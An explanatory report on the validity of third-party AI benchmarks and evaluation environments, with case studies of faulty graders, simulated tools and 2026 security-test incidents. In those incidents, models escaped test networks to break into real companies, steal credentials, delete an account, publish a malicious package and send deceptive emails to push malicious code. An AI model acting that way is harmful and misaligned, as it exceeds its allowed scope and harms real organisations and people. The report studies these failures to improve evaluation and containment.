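# Validity of third-party evaluation environments and benchmarks for AI systems

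## What is a third-party evaluation environment, and what makes it valid?

An evaluation gives an AI system a task and applies a rule to score how well it did. A multiple-choice test can fit in a spreadsheet. An AI agent, however, runs commands, edits files and calls other software over many steps, so whoever writes the test must also supply a working computer with files on it, and perhaps a mock shop or airline booking system. The task, files, machines, tools and network together make up an *evaluation environment*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

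The party that runs a test (the *runner*) is often not the party that built it (the *builder*). An environment is third-party for anyone who relies on it, or on a score from it, without having built it. Developers advertise new models with such scores, and regulators have started to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Whether a score can support these uses is a question of validity, a term AI researchers borrowed from psychological and educational testing.

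### The parts of a test

In one example task, an agent has to repair a web application that lets anyone log in with an empty password field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by the AI company's engineers, uses a flaw of this kind as an illustration. Harbor's *Task Structure*, the documentation of a framework for running agents in isolated containers, lists the files a builder would have to write for such a task.

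The builder first writes a short instruction that describes the flaw and the repair. The environment is a container holding the application's code, plus a settings file. Harbor's sample settings give the container one processor and 2,048 megabytes of memory, limit the agent to 120 seconds, and include a line that turns internet access on or off. The agent has tools to read and edit files and run programs.

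The *harness* and the *scaffold* are two other pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The harness starts the task, passes the agent's actions to the environment and collects the result. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and so makes it an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. Without a scaffold, a model could only write about the login page, so Anthropic's engineers treat any score for "an agent" as a score for the model and scaffold together.

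The *grader* checks whether the agent did the task. Here it consists of two small programs. One tries to log in with an empty password, and the other with no password value at all. If the application refuses both, the grader writes a 1 to a results file, and otherwise a 0. The *score* is usually the average of these numbers over many tasks and repeated attempts. A careful builder also includes a *reference solution*, their own repair of the login page. Harbor can run it in place of an agent to confirm that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but this file is optional. The *transcript* is the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and results in one run.

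Each of these parts can look sound and still be inconsistent with the others. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The task's instruction named a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution read a different file, sampled 100 times a second. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

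### Four kinds of handoff

A *handoff* is the point at which one party passes an environment, or a score from it, to another. The kind of handoff determines what the receiving party can check.

A laboratory may adopt a public benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI providers use or that had won academic awards. The laboratory can read the tasks and graders of an open benchmark, but it brings its own scaffold and often its own harness, so the builder no longer controls how the test runs. Anthropic's experience with the public benchmark CORE-Bench suggests how much this can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then noticed that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved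 chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the repairs and how much from the scaffold.

One company may build environments for several laboratories, as happened with the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026. Any mistake the company makes in building them then affects every customer, and outsiders have no public copy to check for errors.

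A government or non-profit evaluator may test a laboratory's model in its own environment, sharing the score but not the environment. For example, the US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, which developers cannot see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the data secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it also prevents the laboratory from checking whether the questions its model failed were fair.

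Finally, a builder may derive a new benchmark from an old one. SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bug reports from popular Python projects, is a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers selected to remove unreliable tasks, but later analysis found faults in the subset too. Tu and colleagues report that experts re-reviewed 50 tasks for a derived version of the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them, even though the set had already gone through independent review before publication. A derived benchmark keeps any faults in the parts that nobody re-examined, and a reader who sees "Verified" in the title may not know which parts were checked.

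### What validity means

The idea of validity that most AI researchers now cite comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote to settle what a psychologist should investigate before publishing a test. Sometimes the tester cares about a particular outcome, called a criterion, and can compute how well the score predicts it. An employer, for example, might care about a block-manipulation test only for what it predicts. Sometimes the tester can define the full set of relevant tasks, such as the words on a spelling list, and show that the test is a fair sample of them. Often neither is possible, because the tester is interested in something nobody observes directly, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about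 the ability or behaviour it is named after.

In their invented example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does. A sceptic could answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then finds that the score correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The agreement with other signs of anxiety is *convergent* evidence, and the lack of agreement with signs of ambition is *discriminant* evidence, which rules out the ambition interpretation.

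Their most important point for people who use tests they did not build is that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick made this the centre of his theory in a 1989 chapter and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, and that scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting as well as on the questions. If he is right, a test's builder can at most supply evidence for one reading of the score, and anyone who runs the test with a newer model, another scaffold or a different purpose has to ask whether that evidence still applies.

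Messick also named two ways the reading of a score can go wrong. A test can leave out important parts of the construct (*construct underrepresentation*), or something other than the construct can affect the score (*construct-irrelevant variance*), making the test harder or easier for the wrong reasons. Agent tests can err in both directions. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a grader might look for the agent's script at a file path that the instruction never mentioned, so a capable agent could fail. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, Claude gained an advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts.

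Some psychometricians reject so broad a concept and would keep the word "validity" for whether a test measures what it purports to measure. Shepard (2016) replied that simplicity should not be an end in itself, and that the profession had already taught policy-makers, citizens and courts to use the word for high-stakes decisions. The choice of label seems to matter little here, since somebody has to check the use of a score either way.

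Under the wide concept, a benchmark that lacks evidence for an ambitious claim may still support a more modest one. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, which anyone can observe, from "mathematical reasoning", which needs a definition and several indirect indicators. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), relying partly on a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, therefore goes too far when it concludes that many of them are largely useless because they lack evidence of construct validity.

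### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different occasions, samples of tasks, or graders. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a stable part T and random error E, and defines reliability as the variance of T divided by the variance of X. It ranges from 0, when all the differences between scores are noise, to 1, when none of them are.

Agents often get different results when they repeat the same task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³), but at least once in three attempts 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). A report is hard to interpret if it doesn't state which of these measures it uses.

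Validity requires some reliability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot support any interpretation, but reliability is not enough. In another ScienceAgentBench task that Tu and colleagues examined, the instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structure, but the grader searched the list for the drug's ordinary name. Such a grader is perfectly consistent, but it will fail every agent that follows the instruction.

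### Four questions inside one

Somebody who asks whether a benchmark is valid may want to know any of these:

1. Is the environment as described?
2. Is the verdict correct?
3. Would another runner get the same result?
4. Does the score support the claim made from it?

Other authors divide validity differently. Zhu and colleagues distinguish *outcome validity*, where a positive result means that the agent really did the task, from *task validity*, where an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to conditions outside the test), reproducibility and portability. The four questions above are useful in practice because different people hold the answers. For example, only the builder knows what the environment was supposed to contain, and only the person making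 a claim knows what the claim is.

The login task shows how one of these properties can fail while the others hold. Suppose the builder states in the documentation that the container has no internet access, but left access switched on in the settings file. The agent never tries the network. It reads the code and repairs the page, and the grader correctly passes it. A second runner with the same files gets the same result, and the claim that this agent can repair this flaw is true. Only the description is false, and nobody could tell from the score. In a security test, where the agent's job is to attack whatever it can reach, the same setting would matter a great deal.

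A grader can be faulty even when the task description is accurate. It might require a particular error message that the instruction never mentioned, and so fail a repair that correctly refuses empty passwords but words the message differently. This is a *false rejection*. Or the agent's repair might block the two inputs that the grader tries but still accept a password of one space, which the application trims to nothing. Passing that repair is a *false acceptance*. In either case, everyone who runs the evaluation would get the same wrong verdict. False rejections don't undermine a claim that the agent can do *at least* this many tasks, but false acceptances can invalidate it.

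If an agent truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader fails a share r of correct solutions and passes a share a of wrong ones, the agent's score is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. With both error rates at 10%, an agent that solves half the tasks scores 50%, even though one verdict in ten is wrong. Agents that truly solve 80% and 20% of the tasks score 74% and 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. Their order is preserved because the example assumes the same error rates for both agents, but a real grader's error rates can differ between agents. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, found tasks in its own test set that told agents to reach a stated threshold while the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalized models that followed the instruction and favored models that ignored it.

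Results can also differ between runners when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a second laboratory might give the container half the memory, so that the application crashes whenever the agent tries to check its work, and the agent gives up. If the builder never specified the memory, both set-ups fit the description. Both verdicts are correct, since one login page works and the other doesn't, and each laboratory can defend a claim about its own set-up. But in a table comparing models, the gap between the two scores will look like a difference in ability.

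Last, the conclusion may be unsound even if the rest of the evaluation is in order. The agent may repair the page, the grader may score it correctly, and others who run the test may get the same result. That still doesn't show that the agent can secure web applications, because fixing one login flaw is a tiny part of that construct. Testing a hundred more login flaws would make the score steadier but would not make up for the parts of the construct left untested.

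### Why runners seldom repeat the checks

Cronbach and Meehl wanted a test's author to state the proposed interpretation, how well the author thinks the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. They warned that without the evidence, users have to take the interpretation and the author's judgment of its support on faith. People who run AI benchmarks often do this, for understandable reasons.

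Cost is one obstacle to re-examining a benchmark. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which are the least able to re-examine them. AI models can now help cheaply. Tu and colleagues had five of them audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15. But an expert still has to judge whether each reported fault is real, which is more expensive.

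Secrecy can also make validity harder to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators inspect test items by hand where they can. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk of *contamination*, a model's exposure to them in training. Both points are sound, but a builder who keeps test items private may leave outsiders with nothing to inspect.

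Time also limits how thoroughly a laboratory can check an environment. Anthropic's engineers say they do not take a score at face value until someone has examined the details of the test and read some transcripts. A laboratory that receives another party's environment a few days before a release may have time to read a sample of transcripts, but probably not to rebuild the grader, repeat the runs on a second harness and ask experts to solve the tasks.

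## What went wrong when laboratories ran another company's security tests?

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company of about 45 people, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2026 all four confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional story and has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. In a typical test, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular tells the model that it is in a safe environment, often with no internet connection, and that it should do whatever the goal requires. The laboratories also leave out the filters that stop their released models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what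 a model could do without them. This is safe only if the environment is as described. Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

### What the models did

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, six had led to break-ins, at three organisations. A later search found a seventh run, from January.

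Four of the seven runs affected the same company. Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the real site. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also read users' chat histories and deleted an account.

In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems before it recognised the company as real and stopped. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to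 a stranger's machine, changed its settings and read one individual's personal information.

When Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website, again because the site shared its name with the fictional target. A day later, Meta's spokesperson said that the Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company in a similar way (quoted in Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

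Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during the same tests, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google had known since late July but did not disclose this publicly until 18 September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because the companies had suffered no harm and the model had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real service.

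The fault was discovered only because an unrelated accident at a competitor led one customer to review its old transcripts. By then the faulty tests had been in use for at least six months.

### Six untested assumptions

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on a closed network. An open network alone doesn't explain them, though, because models stayed in the simulation in the vast majority of runs. The published accounts point to six assumptions made by the builder, the runner or both.

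| Assumption | Who relied on it | Who could have checked it | A test that would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is closed | Anthropic and OpenAI, which told their models so; Irregular, which did not know of the fault | Builder or runner | Try to reach an outside address from every machine, with every credential that the scenario contains |
| The fictional company's name belongs to nobody | Irregular, and each customer that ran the scenario | Irregular when it chose the name; either party before a run | Look the name up in the domain-name system and in company registers |
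| The target is reachable | Irregular and Anthropic | Irregular, which built the target; Anthropic, which knew how long its runs lasted | Contact the target at intervals during the run, and stop the run if there is no answer |
| The scope is clear | Irregular and Anthropic | Either party, by reading the prompt | Give a colleague the prompt and a list of addresses, and ask which ones the model may attack |
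| The model can end the task | Anthropic | Anthropic, whose harness had the fault | Issue the command in a trial run and see whether the run stops |
| Someone reads the logs | Irregular and Anthropic | Either party | Make one harmless outside connection on purpose and see whether anybody reports it |

A network test has to cover more than the machine on which the model starts. In the Opus 4.7 runs, that machine had direct internet access, so an engineer would have found the problem at once by trying to open a web page from it. The same check might have found nothing in the other cases. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out of the test environment through machines they were supposed to attack, which had their own internet access. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it discovered during the task.

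Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted in August, that it normally checks whether a fictional name overlaps with an existing company or website, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. A lookup in the domain-name system, the internet's directory of addresses, doesn't depend on how well known a site is. Test builders can also use addresses ending in .test or .example, which nobody can register, although a model may take such an address as a sign that the target is fake.

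The malicious package came from the opposite mistake. A document in that scenario named a software package that did not exist in the public registry, so the model could claim the name. A builder therefore has to check whether each name in a scenario is already owned and, if not, whether somebody could claim it.

Two of the seven runs went wrong after the model lost its target. In one, the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, which was foreseeable because Anthropic's runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the other, in January, the model cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it looked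 for other ways to finish.

A dead target also makes the score misleading if the grader checks only for the flag, because the run counts as a failure even though no model could have succeeded. A model cannot safely assume that a dead target means the test is broken, since Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks on purpose and scores the techniques the model tries, according to The Indian Express. A working exit command is therefore especially important in such a test. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working exit command, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

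Anthropic and Irregular describe the instructions on scope differently. Anthropic says that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says that the instructions for the scenario with the shared name included the internal addresses at which to find the target. Both accounts can be true, because listing the target's addresses does not prohibit looking elsewhere. Opus 4.7 concluded that the real company was part of the exercise partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network, in effect treating the network boundary as the limit of scope that the prompt had not stated.

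### One issue or several?

Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company gain access to a production database. It says that its customers' disclosures all concern this one issue and are not materially separate incidents. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular gave the same explanation when Google disclosed its case.

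Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with a problem confined to a single scenario. The first three incidents it reported each came from a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. Distinguishing the environment from the scenarios that run in it partly resolves this conflict. An open network would affect every scenario, while the shared company name affected only one. On that reading, there was one underlying issue, but it affected the whole environment and not just the scenario Irregular identified.

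This difference affects how to fix the problem. Irregular first disabled the affected evaluation, which removes a bad name but doesn't address an open network in other scenarios. It seems to have gone further since. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who says Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

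It is also not entirely clear why the network was open. Anthropic refers to both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a "misconfiguration", which are different faults. If there was a misunderstanding, Irregular may have meant the environment to have some internet access while Anthropic expected none. A misconfiguration would mean that both wanted a closed network and somebody chose the wrong setting. A written specification would prevent the misunderstanding but not the misconfiguration, while a connection test would expose either.

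Irregular says the access was unintentional. It also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. It promises a clearer process for agreeing on each challenge's set-up with customers, which suggests that a misunderstanding was at least part of the cause. Neither company's account includes the specification they had agreed on, if there was one.

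Realism is a serious argument for giving models internet access during tests, and a government evaluator made the same choice in July. But it can only justify access that the company that built the test has disclosed to the laboratory running it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Semafor, described keeping models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

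Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do. She is right that the four disclosures are not four independent pieces of evidence. But some of the mistakes were Anthropic's. It put the statement about internet access into its own prompt without testing it, and the broken abort command was in its own harness. Anthropic concedes that either it or the supplier could have checked the paths to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live or read more transcripts.

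Security experts harshly criticized Irregular's post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, and that Irregular gave no total. He also counted three explanations for the shared name: human oversight, a domain too obscure to notice, and the chance that somebody registers a matching domain after the builder chooses the name. Irregular's proposed remedy, checking names again before each run, would directly address only the third. The post also has no dates, no named people responsible for the repairs and no criteria for judging them, so an outside reader cannot prove anything in it false.

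Some of this criticism is too strict. The first two explanations are compatible, since a reviewer can overlook a domain because it is obscure. The Record also complains that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the victims, but Irregular says in the post that it made sure they knew.

The lack of a total incident count is a more serious fault. The customers' own disclosures add up to at least nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Some of them hit the same company, so there were probably fewer victims. Only Irregular could give the full number, and it has been reluctant to. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer when asked on 7 August whether the problem had affected other customers. Irregular had already informed Google by then. A week later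 it wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks.

A company that builds test environments for competing laboratories has understandable reasons to keep each laboratory's information confidential. The absence of public reports about problems at one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

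### Why reading transcripts was a poor way to find the fault

Irregular explains that the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Such incidents are indeed hard to find by reading transcripts, and the difficulty can be calculated.

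Suppose that a share *p* of all runs ended in a break-in, and that a reviewer reads *n* transcripts at random and never overlooks one. The chance of finding at least one affected run is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Anthropic's first search *p* was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts would then find an affected run only 4.2% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need about 70,400. (Working through these particular 141,006 runs without repeats would bring the number down to about 55,400, because each clean transcript makes the remaining ones slightly more suspect.)

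Reviewing 70,400 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than six years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 2,000 actions and didn't find the real company until about the 1,816th, so a reviewer who skimmed the first half would have seen an ordinary test.

Finding one affected run would not reveal the others. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents each consisted of a single run. Someone who read half of the transcripts would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, but only a 23% chance of seeing all three incidents.

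These figures come from one laboratory's count, since OpenAI, Meta and Google have not said how many runs they searched. Anthropic does not say how many of its 141,006 runs took place in Irregular's environments, so the rate there may have been higher. Even at Irregular's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding an affected run in 1,000 transcripts would be less than 10%.

A connection test avoids the problem because it checks for an open path directly. Break-ins were rare, but the path was there whether or not the model in a given run used it. Trying to reach an outside address once from each machine before the first run would have exposed it. The test can't rule out that somebody will change a setting the next day, and it wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw that a capable model might break through. But it takes minutes, and whoever runs the evaluation can repeat it before every batch.

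The same reasoning weakens Irregular's point about noisy logs. On a network that is supposed to be closed, a monitor only has to detect successful connections to the outside, because none should occur. Telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones becomes hard only when the builder has opened the network on purpose.

Anthropic's own search shows that an investigation can repeat the mistake it is investigating. The first search covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have obtained internet access. To disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for this search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. In August, staff came across that set, which included the January incident, while assembling material for an independent review by METR.

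Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The second method is better because it starts from the traces an open connection leaves rather than from beliefs about which environments were open. It still depends on a model's judgement of the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

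### A test with the internet switched on deliberately

In July 2026, models also acted against real people and services during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates laboratories' models in its own environments. In this case, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's.

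The institute's incident report, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 19 instances, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory, mainly Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used invented identities and deceptive emails to try to get the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

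A connection test would not have revealed a problem here, because the network was open as planned. The prompt was also written more carefully than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause.

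That gap casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompts had made the scope clear. The institute's prompt did define a scope, but only as a list of targets, which leaves unclear whether a model may open an account with a real company or write to a real person to reach a permitted target. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had combined an open network with disabled filters.

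The higher rate makes sampling far more effective. If each of the 19 instances occurred in a different attempt, a random sample of 18 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. More transcripts would be needed if several instances came from the same attempt. The institute detected the activity through security monitoring rather than sampling. The monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January incident, by comparison, went unnoticed for about seven months.

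The Record presents the institute's report as the better model of disclosure because it names the models, counts the incidents, gives the times of detection and commits to an independent review. The laboratories still learned of the incidents only after a delay. OpenAI learned on 3 August, six days after the alarm, what its model had done in someone else's environment.

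## Do the simulated tools do what they tell the model they did?

In the security tests, the prompt contained the false statement about the environment. Tool responses can also give a model false information about its environment. When an agent cancels a flight in a benchmark, it calls a function that the builder wrote to stand in for an airline's computer system. The function should change a mock database and report what it did. If it reports a change it never made, the agent continues as if the change had happened, and the grader may count the change as done.

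Graders rely on the state these tools leave behind or the messages they return. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. In its telecom tasks, the grader checks only the state left by the tool calls, such as whether the customer's phone has a connection again. MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers built to test agents on a simulated health-record system, grades an order from the agent's request and the message the tool returned. A faulty tool can corrupt either kind of evidence by leaving the wrong state or returning the wrong message.

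### Turning a description into a test

Most benchmark audits examine the task files or the graders and assume the tools work correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, reviewed the 27 fault categories in three published audit schemes and found none for a tool that reports a change it did not make. They then checked 34 tools that are supposed to change something, for example by placing an order or cancelling a booking: 19 in tau2-bench, 7 in AgentDojo, 5 in MM-ToolSandbox and 3 in MedAgentBench.

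The method uses an idea from software engineering called a *contract*, which is a list of conditions that a piece of code must satisfy, written so that a program can test them. In tau2-bench's telecom domain, the refuel_data tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to the description in its code, which the audit presumes the model can see, the tool checks that the line is active and that the customer owns it, and raises an error if either check fails.

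To write the contract, someone turns each of these sentences into a condition on the database. For example, "Line status must be Active" becomes a rule that if the line with the given number doesn't have the status Active, the tool must return an error and leave the database unchanged. Each condition cites the file and line number it comes from, and a script checks that the quoted words are there. The script can't check that the condition means the same as the sentence, so this step depends on judgement.

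The checker then starts a fresh copy of the environment, saves the database, calls the tool and saves the database again. For each condition, it looks for one call that satisfies it and one that violates it. In this case it found a suspended line, L1009, and requested 40 GB of extra data for it. The tool returned "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data for line L1009 for $80.00". The saved copies showed that the line's extra data had gone from 0 to 40 GB and that the customer had a new draft bill for $80. The code that should have refused the request was commented out, so it never ran.

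The amount is artificial. The agent's written policy lets it add at most 2 GB, which would have cost $4 at the same price. But the check is missing regardless of the amount. Later runs used the refuelling call from the benchmark's own reference solutions, and it also succeeded on suspended lines.

The way the tools were made may help explain how the fault survived. Barres and colleagues had a language model write the tools, the mock database and the unit tests from one requirements document, then corrected the code by hand until all the tests passed. That procedure catches only faults that the tests cover. Neither the procedure nor the audit explains why anyone disabled the check.

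### Six kinds of fault

Bellibatlu and colleagues define six classes of defect, each as a rule the checker can apply to the saved copies of the environment, the values the agent supplied and the message that came back.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the promised change is missing | MedAgentBench confirms an order and saves nothing |
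| Unenforced precondition | The tool goes ahead although a condition it should check is false | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended line |
| Ignored argument | A value that should matter makes no difference to the resulting state | AgentDojo's car-rental tool accepts an end time and does not store it |
| Partial effect | Some of the promised changes happen and others don't | tau2-bench cancels a flight reservation but does not release the seats |
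| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leads to a state that should be impossible | None found in a published benchmark; an invented case would be two passengers in one seat |
| Reset leak | A reset does not restore the starting state, so one attempt can affect the next | None found in a published benchmark |

The 34 tools had seven confirmed defects. An eighth finding is listed separately because it concerns graders rather than tools. MedAgentBench's graders conclude that a record changed without checking the record.

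AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can use tools without obeying malicious instructions planted in the data they read, has several of the subtler faults. Its car-rental tool does not record the end time in the database but repeats it in the success message, so an agent would have no reason to suspect a problem. A tool for inviting people to a Slack workspace takes an email address for the invitation but never uses it. A banking tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but cannot make a recurring payment non-recurring, and it reports that it has updated the payment in both cases.

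The authors later extended the audit to all 25 of AgentDojo's state-changing tools and found that at least 5 did not match their descriptions. Nobody had suspected one of these, a calendar tool, before the checker ran. Its description says that a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tool only changes the event's status. The tools for listing and searching events ignore that status, so they still show the event.

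### A health record that never changes

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians, half of which may require the agent to record a measurement or order a test, a drug or a referral. The agent sends GET requests to read from a server that holds the records of about 100 patients, and POST requests to add to those records. GET requests reach the server. When the agent sends a POST request, the harness checks only that it can read the attached data and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark carries out the request.

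The grader then searches the transcript for that message and compares the content of the request with the expected order. The audit covered the graders for all 150 action tasks. For 60 tasks, the grader uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also looks something up on the server but still judges the order itself from the transcript. No grader can read the new record back, because it doesn't exist.

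The maintainers disclose this in their paper. They write that they send only GET requests to the server because it takes around 90 seconds to start, and that the harness reports success after a simple check of each POST request. They also describe the grading as a check on whether the content of the request is correct. Someone who reads the whole paper can therefore work out exactly what the benchmark measures.

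The reason they give is sensible, but the time saved is modest. Restarting the server before each of the 150 action tasks would add 3.75 hours per model if the tasks ran one after another, and less if they ran in parallel. It would also ensure that every task started from an identical record.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the audit, looked at what the shortcut hides. The researchers ran 50 of the tasks repeatedly with two small open-weight models, for 1,000 runs in all. The models sent 189 requests for tests or referrals, but the server held none of them afterwards. The researchers then sent one such order to the real server at two addresses that the models had used. The server created the order at the first address and returned an error at the second, but the benchmark would have told the agent that both requests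 had succeeded.

None of the 251 runs that passed had sent an order to an address that a real server would refuse, so the error didn't inflate the number of passes. It may well lower scores instead. A real server would have returned an error, and the agent could have tried again. MedAgentBench reports that the order succeeded, so the agent stops and fails the task. The study didn't test how many agents would have recovered, and larger models may rarely use the wrong address.

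The start-up time is also a weak reason for hiding refusals, because an order the server refuses leaves nothing to clean up. Even an accepted order may not require a restart, since the researchers deleted the order the server had created after their own test.

### Is a disclosed simplification harmless?

Every simulated environment leaves things out, so an auditor needs a way to tell acceptable simplifications from faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is benign if and only if the agent is told about it. A comment in the source code does not count, because the agent never sees it. By the same reasoning, a disclosure in MedAgentBench's paper does not count. The builder can fix such a fault by correcting either the code or the description given to the agent.

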